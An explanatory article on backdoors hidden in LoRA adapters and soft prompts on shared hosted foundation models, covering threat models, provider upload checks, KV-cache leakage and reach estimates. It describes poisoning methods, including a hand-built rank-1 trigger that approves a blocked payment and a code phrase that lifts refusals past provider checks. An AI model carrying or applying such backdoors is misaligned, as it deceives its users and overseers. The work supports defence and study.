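# Backdoors in the small trainable parameters of a frozen, centrally hosted foundation model

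## Shared frozen models, adapters and backdoors

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once, on very broad data, so that other people can adapt it to particular tasks. Many companies offer such models as a hosted service. The company keeps one copy, the *base model*, in its servers' memory. This model is *frozen*, meaning that no customer's training changes it. A customer who wants special behaviour, such as a bank that wants its own help desk, trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that the service applies only to that customer's requests. The customers who share the base model are *tenants*.

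A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker has trained or written into a model and that appears only when a *trigger*, a chosen word, phrase or condition, is present. Otherwise the model behaves as its owner expects. In the hosted arrangement, an attacker may control only a small share of the parameters, often less than one per cent, while many people depend on the rest. The way the base model and the adapters are combined to handle a request determines whether that share is enough to create a backdoor, who could gain control of it and how many users would be affected.

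### One copy of the model, many customers

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed adapters for settings such as cloud services, where tasks arrive from customers one after another. The usual method at the time was *full fine-tuning*, which may change every weight of the model and so leaves the provider with a complete new model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, compared the storage needed for GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies at 350 gigabytes each take up 35 terabytes, while one base model with a hundred adapters of 35 megabytes each takes up about 354 gigabytes.

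GPU memory is a bigger problem than disk space, because it is scarce and a model has to occupy it while running. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) keeps a single copy of the base model on a GPU and handles requests for many different adapters together. It did twelve times as much work as other serving systems of the time and added two milliseconds per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need, which lets one GPU serve thousands of adapters. Sharing a base model this way is now ordinary practice, and the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes enterprise deployments that run thousands of specialised adapters on one base.

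Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes how a current system handles a request. The request names a customer's model, and the service matches that name to one fixed, saved version of an adapter. If that version is active on the GPU, the system starts generating text at once. If it is in CPU memory, the system first moves it to the GPU, and if it is in neither place, the system first fetches the file from shared storage and loads it. The base model stays in place throughout. Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million adapters this way and, in other tests, ran the system on base models with more than a trillion parameters.

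Requests from different tenants can share a batch. The GPU multiplies all of them by the base weights in one operation, then adds the contribution of each request's own adapter. A customer's model is therefore a shared base and a small file that the server combines for the duration of a request, rather than a separate object.

### LoRA

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers *x* into another list, *Wx*. Full fine-tuning adds to *W* a correction as big as *W* itself. Hu and colleagues required the correction to be the product of two thin matrices:

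W′ = W + BA

Here *W* is the frozen *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r*, and *A* is *r* × *k*. The *rank*, *r*, is much smaller than either *d* or *k*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the layer then produces *Wx + BAx*. This sum makes shared serving possible, because the server can compute *Wx* for all requests together and *BAx* separately for each one. Matrix *A* reduces the *k* input numbers to *r*, and *B* maps those *r* numbers to *d* outputs. *B* starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect before training. In practice, *BA* is multiplied by a constant, α/*r*, which reduces the need to retune the training when the rank changes.

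A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical size, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 update needs 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each for *B* and *A*, or 131,072 in all, which is 0.78% of the original. The product *BA* is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so every weight in *W′* can differ from its counterpart in *W*. But the update is restricted, because everything it does to an input has to pass through sixteen numbers.

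A model can still learn quite a lot under that restriction. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments from 2025, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can store. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, still has about three million parameters. These results don't establish whether a low-rank update can also hold a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears, but the adapter's small file size is no reason to assume it can't.

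A provider can also deploy a LoRA adapter by adding *BA* to *W* once and keeping the result. Hu and colleagues liked this because the merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. But every merged model is a full-sized copy, so a provider with many tenants loses the advantage of sharing, and Sheng and colleagues argue for keeping the adapter and base separate for that reason. Merging also matters for security because it hides the change from anyone who doesn't have the original base to subtract, whereas an unmerged adapter is a file that somebody can inspect.

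### Soft prompts and bottleneck adapters

A *soft prompt* changes a language model's input and leaves its weights alone. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed extra vectors in front of the user's text and let training set their values freely, so they need not correspond to any word. The number of trainable parameters is the number of vectors times their length. For T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, five vectors of 4,096 numbers come to 20,480 parameters. The main experiments used a hundred vectors. At the 11-billion size, these matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but with smaller models they lagged behind. Serving is simple because the server only has to attach each customer's vectors to that customer's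 requests. When prompts started from the names of the possible answers, the real words nearest to the trained vectors were usually still those names, but Lester and colleagues could not interpret the vectors beyond that.

Bottleneck adapters, the older design of Houlsby and colleagues, are small networks inserted into the base model, two to a layer. Each one projects its input from *d* numbers down to *m*, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to *d* and adds the result to the input. This takes 2*md* + *d* + *m* parameters, or 135,184 for *d* = 4,096 and *m* = 16, which is close to the LoRA example. On GLUE, an earlier set of language tasks, the method scored 80.0 on average against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while adding 3.6% to the parameters for each task. The adapters slow the model down because they have to run in sequence with the layers around them. Hu and colleagues measured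 delays of 21% to 30% on short single requests to a medium-sized GPT-2. The word "adapter" originally meant this design. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses it for any method whose trained part is small and modular, and that broader sense is still used.

### What counts as a backdoor

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. Small language models learn to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The user often suggests an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the training data teach the model to give the right answer regardless, so that a user who proposes Quito still gets Lima. Khilar then altered a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the front and changing the target answer to agree with the user. The finished model corrects the user as before, except when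 the question opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it says Quito. The phrase is the trigger, and the agreement it switches on is the *payload*. (Khilar used full fine-tuning, but the definitions are the same for an adapter.)

Two numbers describe such a model. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

attack success rate = triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's output ÷ all triggered test inputs

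*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Khilar's working backdoors have an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor. Both figures are needed, because a model that always agreed with the user would also score 1.00 on triggered questions, but its owner would quickly notice. It also helps to measure how often an untouched model gives the attacker's output on the same triggered inputs, because only the excess over that rate is due to the attack.

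Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the attacker's aim as a training objective. With θ for the frozen base parameters and φ for the adapter, training looks for the φ that makes this sum, averaged over the training data, as small as possible:

L(f(x; θ, φ), y) + L(f(x*; θ, φ), y_b)

*L* measures the model's error and *f* is the model's output. The term with *x* and *y* covers ordinary inputs and their correct answers, and it keeps clean accuracy up. The term with *x\** and *y_b* covers triggered inputs and the attacker's chosen answers. Apart from the triggered examples, this is ordinary adapter training, so someone who takes no part in the training run can still cause a backdoor by slipping such examples into the dataset, which is called *data poisoning*.

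Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss such a backdoor. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and a tester would not know the length. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects examples that include a dropped letter, a grammatical construction, a passage in mock-Shakespearean English and a condition spread over several turns of a conversation.

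### What a threat model states

Whether somebody can backdoor a hosted adapter depends on the attacker's limits, so the claim is too vague to test without a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a threat model should specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that without these a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They were writing about doctored inputs to a finished model, and they mention backdooring only as something that an attacker without limits might do.

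In the Quartz ledger case, the attacker wants the model to endorse wrong answers on command. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know the model and all its parameters, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and read the replies. Capability means what the attacker can change. Khilar's attacker is strong and can choose the trigger, the payload and which parameters to train. A tenant, an adapter publisher, a supplier of training data and an insider at the provider would each have different and mostly fewer options.

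On a shared host, whom a backdoor can harm depends on its *reach*, the set of requests that pass through the altered parameters. The server applies each adapter only to the requests that select it, so an altered adapter reaches only that adapter's users, whereas an altered base model can reach every tenant. An attacker who can alter only an adapter that nobody else uses cannot harm other tenants with the backdoor, however high the attack success rate.

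*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates from different threat models or for different objectives cannot be compared directly. The same applies to adapters. For example, a 95% success rate describes a very different danger when the attacker trained the adapter than when they contributed a few examples to its dataset.

A customer who fine-tunes an adapter on harmful requests and compliant answers, so that the model stops refusing, and then uses that adapter personally is misusing the model rather than backdooring it. This may break the provider's rules and may hurt people outside the service, but the customer gets the requested behaviour on every request, with no trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call abnormal behaviour a backdoor if specific inputs control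 it and the model is otherwise normal, and safety alignment drift if safety behaviour shifts across the board. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, likewise put backdoor poisoning under violations of integrity and privacy and list misuse separately.

The two can overlap, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A customer might train the adapter so that the model stops refusing requests only after a code phrase, which lets it pass the provider's safety checks. This is a backdoor by the definition above, and the customer is using it to deceive the provider.

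## What hosted services let each attacker change

To hide a code phrase in an adapter, a customer needs a way to influence the adapter's numbers, and hosting companies offer three. Some companies train the adapter themselves on a dataset the customer supplies. Some let the customer direct each training step through an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another. Others accept an adapter file that the customer made elsewhere. A customer who uploads a file can choose every number in it, while one who can only supply data affects the numbers indirectly.

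### The provider trains on the customer's data

In OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains a model on them, and the customer sends requests to that model but never receives its parameters. A customer who controls only the dataset sets the balance between ordinary and triggered inputs mainly by choosing how many examples of each to include. The provider receives the whole dataset before training, so it can search for suspicious examples.

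OpenAI is closing this service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products it is retiring. On 7 May 2026, it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it stopped new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will also be unable to create new jobs. The notice gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found or feared backdoors.

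Finished fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI scheduled the retirement of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for 23 October 2026. A backdoor already trained into a model on a newer base would keep working after January.

The closure reduces the use of services in which the provider controls how a customer's data changes the model's parameters. It doesn't affect training APIs or adapter uploads, which give the customer more control. Customers of other providers can also still choose settings without writing the training code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents LoRA customisation with ranks of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and an option to merge the finished adapter into the base model. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, rank 128 means about a million trainable numbers, or 6.25% of the number in the original matrix.

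### The customer directs the training

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* is a service for people who want to run their own training but don't own GPUs. The customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, with their own data and their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. One command tells the service to calculate how each adapter parameter should change to reduce the loss, and another applies the change. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so the base model stays frozen, and the customer can download the trained adapter weights.

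Thinking Machines Lab's *ServiceClient*, the reference page for the main programming commands, lists a default rank of 32 and no maximum. Customers can switch training on or off separately for the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the final layer that turns the model's internal state into words. They can also write a custom loss, which receives the probabilities the model gave to the target words, along with values the customer attaches to each example. A customer could use one of these values as a weight to make a few triggered examples count as much as thousands of ordinary ones. Nobody can do this as directly by uploading a dataset.

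A custom loss can't access the base model's internal calculations, but an attacker can usually study those outside the service, because Tinker works with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists bases from Nvidia, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and others, as well as the company's own, ranging from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. A Tinker customer attacking an adapter therefore typically has white-box knowledge.

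Sharing the resulting adapter takes very little work. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*, the owner of a training run can publish a saved adapter so that other Tinker users can load it from its address. A single command, described in the company's command-line guide *tinker checkpoint*, uploads an adapter to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The upload is private by default. The adapters in the guide's sample listing are 88 and 102 megabytes, excluding the data needed to resume training.

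Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company the right to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review, but state that it has no obligation to do so. The company can also suspend an account that poses a security risk. The terms don't show how much it actually reviews. Baseten, another hosting company, offers a product called Loops with nearly the same commands as Tinker, including one for downloading a saved adapter.

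### The customer uploads a finished adapter

An upload service takes no part in training, so the provider never sees the dataset. Cloudflare's guide *Using LoRA adapters* covers its Workers AI service, which runs uploaded adapters on a selection of base models. Together AI and Weights & Biases also accept adapters. Sail Research's *LoRAs* describes a similar service at a smaller host for one base model, Kimi-K2.6. In every case the customer already has the adapter's weights and doesn't need to download them.

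| Service | Rank limit | Size limit | Where the file may come from | Documented check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 32 | Under 300 MB; 100 adapters per account | Direct upload | None beyond the limits on format, size, rank and base model |
| Together AI | None stated | None stated | Customer's machine, Hugging Face, or a signed link to cloud storage | File is in safetensors format and fits the base model |
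| W&B | None stated | None stated | A stored file in the customer's W&B account | None beyond rules on format and base model |
| Sail Research | 32 | 100 GiB per file | Direct upload | Adapter loads and completes one request |

The limits seem to exist for engineering reasons, and they have loosened. An earlier copy of Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* listed limits of rank 8, files under 100 megabytes and 30 adapters per account. Fireworks AI, another host, once required a rank between 4 and 64, and a minimum rank makes little sense as a security measure.

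The documented checks test whether a file will run. A backdoored adapter is well-formed, so it would pass all of them. Sail's check is the only one in the table that involves running the model, and its single request would reveal a backdoor only if it happened to contain the trigger. Sail also lets customers use an adapter while that check is pending or if the system could not complete it, and blocks only adapters that have failed. Any of these companies may run further checks that it doesn't publish, perhaps deliberately.

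Together AI merges an uploaded adapter into a copy of the base model and runs that copy on an endpoint dedicated to the customer, unlike the shared serving described earlier. For some base models, customers who trained their adapters on Together's own platform can attach several to one running base and choose among them at each request. W&B loads an adapter when a request includes its storage address, which is closer to the usual arrangement of many adapters sharing one base.

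### Five attackers

These arrangements give different people a way in. The table sets out what each could do on a service that works as designed.

| Attacker | Can write | Can see | Cannot touch | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The dataset, the training steps or the whole adapter, depending on the service | Replies from their own model; the adapter, if the service allows downloads; the base model, if its weights are open | The hosted base model; other tenants' adapters | People who use the customer's product; the provider, if the backdoor gets past its checks |
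| Adapter publisher | Every number in the adapter before release | The open-weight base model that the adapter fits | The hosted base model; the adopting customer's data and other adapters | Customers who adopt the adapter, and their users |
| Data contributor | Some of the training examples | Their own examples; the finished model's replies, if they can query it | The other examples, the training settings and all parameters | Users of any adapter trained on those examples |
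| Base-model supplier or provider insider | The base model; an insider may also be able to swap adapters or redirect requests | The supplier sees the base model; an insider may see almost everything | The supplier cannot change adapters that customers train later; an insider's limits depend on internal controls | Potentially every tenant |
| Fellow tenant | Their own adapter and requests | Their own replies, and how long these take | The base model; other tenants' adapters | Nobody else, provided that isolation holds |

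A customer can be an attacker even though the model is theirs, because the person who trains an adapter is often not the person who relies on it. A contractor might build a bank's help desk, hand over an adapter that passes every test, and keep the trigger secret. Or the customer might build an assistant for the public and train it to behave in ways its users would object to if they knew.

An adapter publisher has the same control over the file and potentially many more victims. Li and colleagues point out that users can download shared adapters and run them immediately, with no institution reviewing them first. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people download adapters from strangers because adapters are small, easy to try and often better than the base model at a particular task. This answers a long-standing objection to backdoor research, that nobody would download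 a stranger's language model when reputable companies give theirs away.

Hosts make it easy to adopt adapters that other people have published. Cloudflare points its customers to a collection of compatible adapters on Hugging Face. Together AI imports directly from that site and lets the customer name an exact revision, but doesn't require one. A customer who tests one revision and then imports the repository without naming that revision could receive a later version with different contents. On Fireworks AI, an account can publish a model in the public catalogue and keep control of it while anyone else with an account can deploy it.

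The data contributor is the weakest attacker in the table, and perhaps the hardest to exclude. A company that trains on support conversations accepts text from everyone who writes to its support desk. It makes little difference whether the company uses a data-upload service or a training API, because the poisoned examples arrive with the rest of the training data.

Base-model suppliers and provider insiders can alter parameters that every tenant depends on. Thinking Machines Lab disclaims responsibility for other companies' models beyond making them available, so its terms give Tinker customers no assurance about those base models. Base-model poisoning also raises the separate problem of auditing a provider from outside. An insider could also replace one tenant's adapter file with another, without poisoning the base model.

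*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent that kind of substitution. The attacker controls the host machine, the storage and the network. The model runs inside a trust domain, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from the machine's operator. Before the client sends any input, and before the adapter's owner releases the key that decrypts the adapter, each checks a hardware-signed report identifying the software that is running. In the experiments, the system rejected altered software before the client sent its input or the owner released the key. Across 400 dialogues, it produced the same tokens as ordinary inference in the same trust domain and took about 1% longer.

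That 1% excludes the overhead of the trust domain and of running on a CPU rather than a GPU. The system also serves only one fixed adapter, so it isn't yet a design for a host with thousands of tenants. The test machine's firmware was out of date, which the researchers accepted for the experiment. More fundamentally, hardware attestation can only confirm that the server is running the files both sides approved, so the system will still run a backdoor that was already in the approved adapter or base model.

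### Why an adapter's backdoor stays put

A LoRA layer produces Wx + BᵢAᵢx on a request from tenant *i* and Wx + BⱼAⱼx on one from tenant *j*. The second expression doesn't contain *Bᵢ* or *Aᵢ*, so nothing tenant *i* puts in those matrices can change tenant *j*'s output. This is true even when both requests are in the same batch, because the server keeps a separate row of numbers for each one. Training doesn't break the separation either, because it leaves *W* unchanged. A higher rank or a better training method therefore wouldn't let a backdoor in one tenant's adapter affect another tenant's output.

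The arithmetic depends on the server picking the right matrices. At Sail Research, two organisations can each own an adapter called "funnier-v1", so the service has to use the account to work out which one a request refers to. A mistake there would send one customer's requests through another's adapter. The arithmetic also depends on *x*, the layer's input, being unaffected by anyone else's adapter, and caching can break this condition.

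To produce each new word, a transformer consults two vectors, a key and a value, that it has calculated for every earlier token at every layer. Servers store these in a *KV cache* so that they don't have to calculate them again, and many go further and reuse them between requests that begin with the same text, such as a long standard instruction. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how such systems find a match. They divide the text into blocks and calculate a fingerprint for each from its tokens and the fingerprint before it:

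h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. The fingerprint depends only on the text, not on who sent it. With one unmodified model, this doesn't cause incorrect results, because the same text always gives the same keys and values.

With adapters, the same text no longer always produces the same cached vectors. An adapter that changes the key or value matrices changes these vectors directly. One that changes only other matrices still changes the next layer's input, and so the keys and values from that layer on. If the server looked up the cache by text alone, tenant *j* could receive vectors produced by tenant *i*'s adapter, which might carry some of that adapter's behaviour. Including the adapter's identity in the first fingerprint prevents this but reduces reuse.

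Engineers have noticed this problem, and *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) cites a report titled "Automatic Prefix Caching might conflict with multi-LoRA". Providers still have a reason to share caches, because separate caches for thousands of adapters use a great deal of memory. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies what a server gains and how much quality it loses when it deliberately reuses cached prefixes across adapters. This work does not show that a trained backdoor can travel between tenants through a cache, but the route is plausible, and a provider has to close it deliberately.

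Researchers have found other ways for tenants to affect each other through caches, and the best established is spying. A request whose opening is already in the cache gets its first word back sooner, so an attacker can test guesses about another user's prompt by timing the responses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes two attacks, PromptPeek and InputSnatch, that reconstruct other users' prompts this way with only ordinary access. A fellow tenant may therefore be able to see more than the table lists, although seeing a prompt doesn't change the answer to it.

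*HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack that takes control of a model's output by exploiting systems that reuse a passage's cached vectors wherever the passage appears in a prompt. Earlier attacks of this sort, such as flipping bits in the stored value vectors, needed system-level access to the cache. *BlockJack* (2026) describes fault attacks on the table that records which block of physical memory holds each part of a request's cache. A corrupted entry directs one tenant's reads and writes to the wrong block. These attacks bypass the adapter, and their effects last only as long as the cached data, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights until someone replaces them.

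### Shared parts between the adapter and the base

Isolation also weakens if adapters stop being fully separate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, propose splitting each adapter in two to save memory:

ΔWᵢ = W̄ + δᵢ

In a system called SALT, the server permanently keeps *W̄* on the GPU, a shared component of about rank 16 for a whole domain, such as mathematics or coding. The customer trains only *δᵢ*, of rank 1 or 2. SALT cuts the memory per adapter by up to sixteen times and raises throughput by up to 51% when the connection between main memory and the GPU is the bottleneck.

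In SALT, the provider trains *W̄* on public data and then freezes it, so no customer can alter what the others receive. The paper criticises alternatives that keep updating a shared component as each new customer's data arrives, because every update silently changes the model for existing customers. Under such a scheme, a customer who poisoned their own training data could conceivably insert a backdoor into the shared component. The paper treats these updates as a problem of interference and data isolation, and does not test an attack.

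SALT's design avoids that route but creates a new target of intermediate size. Someone who poisoned the public coding data, or an insider who edited the coding component, would affect every customer whose adapter is built on that component. These customers might not know which component their adapter uses, because the system can assign one automatically after examining their data.

### A reach calculation

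The expected number of requests a backdoor affects is the product of three quantities:

affected requests = requests routed through the altered part × share containing the trigger × attack success rate

The figures below are illustrative. An imaginary service handles ten million requests a day, spread evenly over a thousand tenants. One request in a thousand contains the trigger, and the attack success rate is 90%.

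| Altered part | Requests through it per day | Affected requests per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| One tenant's adapter | 10,000 | 9 |
| A published adapter that 50 tenants use | 500,000 | 450 |
| A shared component under 200 tenants' adapters | 2,000,000 | 1,800 |
| The base model | 10,000,000 | 9,000 |

A backdoor in the base model has a thousand times the reach of one in a single adapter because there are a thousand tenants. This comparison assumes that trigger frequency and success rate are the same for both attacks, but in practice they would differ. An attacker who knows that an adapter serves a bank can choose a trigger that bank customers often type. If 5% of requests contain it, the single adapter affects 450 requests a day, as many as the adapter with fifty adopters. A backdoor in the base model has to survive whatever adapters the tenants add. If its success rate fell to 20%, it would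 affect 2,000 requests a day, still over two hundred times the single adapter's original nine.

Attackers who type the trigger themselves control the share of traffic that contains it, but they can only attack systems they can send text to. An adapter inside a company's private tool may handle thousands of requests a day, none of which such an attacker can send. The formula also counts all requests equally, whatever they do, although a few wrongly approved payments may matter more than thousands of rude replies.

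### Adapters in circulation and known incidents

How many adapters people share is surprisingly hard to establish. On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted those attached to four popular base models on Hugging Face:

| Base model | Shared adapters | Of which LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7b-hf | 1,909 | 1,836 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 |

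That makes 4,543 adapters, about 95% of them LoRA. A search of the whole site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) puts the number on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands but gives no count. These figures need not conflict, since the site has had another year to grow, but only the smaller figures have a stated method.

These figures also don't show how many adapters are on hosted services. Liu and colleagues think that people mostly run shared LoRAs on their own machines, where no provider monitors them. The base models also change quickly. Tinker retired its Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in June 2026, and an adapter made for one base model is generally useless on another.

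A web search found no confirmed case of a trained backdoor in an adapter that other people were using, though one search could easily miss one. The closest matches were traditional malware. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository called "test-lora-weights", reported on 5 May 2026. Its files were named like LoRA weights but used pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens it. In a controlled test, opening the files started a shell, collected information about the machine and its files, and connected to outside servers, all before a language model processed any text.

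*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar upload from March 2026. It contained a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that opened it, and no real model weights. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it when it was discovered. The safetensors format, which Together AI requires, prevents this type of attack because it stores only numbers and their descriptions, but it can still store a backdoor, which consists of numbers.

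These cases show that attackers upload harmful files under the names of models and adapters, and that people download at least some of them. A trained backdoor would be no harder to distribute. Red Hat (2026), the software company, reproduced one as a demonstration, training it in about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. The adapter had a rank of 16 and a size of about 35 megabytes, both well within Cloudflare's limits, although its base model, a small Qwen, isn't one of the types listed in Cloudflare's guide. Red Hat complains that people scan programs for viruses and sign container images, but do neither for adapter files.

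The lack of known cases is weak evidence because a backdoor is much harder to notice than malware. Malware makes network connections that a scanner or an analyst can observe. A backdoored adapter behaves normally until its trigger appears, and then a victim may see only a wrong answer, which language models also give without a backdoor. Suppose fifty backdoored adapters were in circulation and each had a 1% chance of being discovered and publicly reported. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each had a 50% chance, hearing about none would be practically impossible. The absence of reports is therefore evidence against widespread attacks with obvious effects, but hardly any evidence against a few subtle ones.

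## Theory of what a low-rank update can learn

In principle, a backdoor needs only rank 1, and hosting services commonly allow ranks of 32 or higher. A harder question is whether training on poisoned data tends to produce a backdoor at low rank. The main theoretical work on this question argues that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does.

### A backdoor of rank one

At rank 1, the matrix *B* shrinks to a single column of numbers, *b*, and *A* to a single row, *a*. The layer's output becomes

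Wx + b(a·x)

The number *a·x* is the sum of each entry of *a* times the matching entry of *x*, and it measures how much of the pattern *a* the input *x* contains. The update adds *a·x* times *b* to the output, so it adds nothing when *a·x* = 0.

A toy layer receives three numbers and produces two scores, one for rejecting a payment and one for approving it. The higher score determines the decision. The rows of *W* are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the attacker chooses *a* = (1, −1, 0) and *b* = (0, 3).

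| Input | *x* | Original scores (reject, approve) | *a·x* | Scores with the update |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Clean | (2, 2, 1) | (5, 2) | 0 | (5, 2) |
| With the trigger | (4, 0, 1) | (9, 0) | 4 | (9, 12) |
| Clean, slight overlap | (2.1, 2, 1) | (5.2, 2) | 0.1 | (5.2, 2.3) |
| Clean, large overlap | (3, 0.5, 1) | (7, 0.5) | 2.5 | (7, 8) |

Without the update, the layer gives the triggered payment a rejection score of 9 and an approval score of 0. The update adds 4 × 3 = 12 to the approval score, so the payment is approved. The update does not change the layer's output on the first clean input.

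For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one update takes 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05% of the original. That is enough to hold a backdoor if some pattern in the layer's input reliably separates triggered requests from clean ones. The frozen model's earlier layers produce this pattern from the trigger phrase, and the update's input vector *a* can detect it. An adapter publisher who can study an open-weight base model may be able to find such a pattern and set the update's numbers by hand.

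The last two rows of the table are more realistic because clean inputs almost never have exactly zero overlap with *a*. A small overlap is harmless because it changes the scores by less than the correct answer's lead. A large one makes the model approve a payment that nobody tampered with, which lowers clean accuracy and might expose the attacker. The update has no threshold, so a larger *b* strengthens both the backdoor and the effect of these accidental overlaps. Wide layers help the attacker because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64. But a language model's internal vectors aren't random, and phrases that resemble the trigger will probably share some of its direction.

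The example also doesn't show whether training would produce a useful *a* and *b*. A data contributor can't set either one directly and has to rely on ordinary training to produce them.

There is some evidence that trained adapters do end up this simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They recorded what one adapted layer added to the model's internal state at forty tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. The forty vectors nearly all lay along a single line, so the adapter was in effect using one of its 64 dimensions.

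That measurement left out the study's one backdoor task, in which the model should pick a risky option when a trigger is present and a safe one otherwise. For this task, Wang and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the same kind, the model switched between risky and safe options almost perfectly, even though the added vector was always the same. They tentatively explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier words. The added vector seems to make the last token attend to the trigger, and when they restored the original look-up vectors in all the later layers, the trigger stopped working.

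So a backdoor may not need *a·x*, because the frozen model can supply the condition itself. The result covers only prompts like those in training. The backdoored model did worse than the untouched model when tested on whether it could report that it had a backdoor.

### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compare LoRA with full fine-tuning when an attacker has corrupted the training data. They conclude that LoRA is more robust to backdoor poisoning but less robust to untargeted poisoning, where the attacker corrupts labels to make the model worse in general, with no trigger.

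They start from a definition of *training-time robustness*. Train a model once on clean data and once on a poisoned version of the same data, compare the changes to its parameters at each step, and take the largest difference for any single parameter:

M = average over training of max |Δθ(clean) − Δθ(poisoned)|

A small *M* means the poison barely changed the course of training. Nobody can calculate *M* from a model's design alone, because it depends on every step of a long training run. Liang and colleagues therefore replace it with a quantity based on the *neural tangent kernel*, a standard tool for analysing how networks learn.

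The kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's answer to another. If *f*(*x*) is the output on input *x*, and ∇*f*(*x*) lists how sensitive that output is to each trainable parameter, then

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and one small step of training on *x′* changes the output on *x* by roughly −η · e(x′) · K(x, x′). Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *e*(*x′*) is the error signal from the training example. Suppose *K* is 5 for a pair of payment requests and 0.1 for a payment request and a recipe. A step on the first payment request then moves the model's answer on the second fifty times as far as its answer on the recipe.

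In a real network, the sensitivities change during training, so the kernel does too. Liang and colleagues work in the theoretical limit where every layer is infinitely wide. In that limit, the kernel stays fixed, and its initial value determines the whole course of training.

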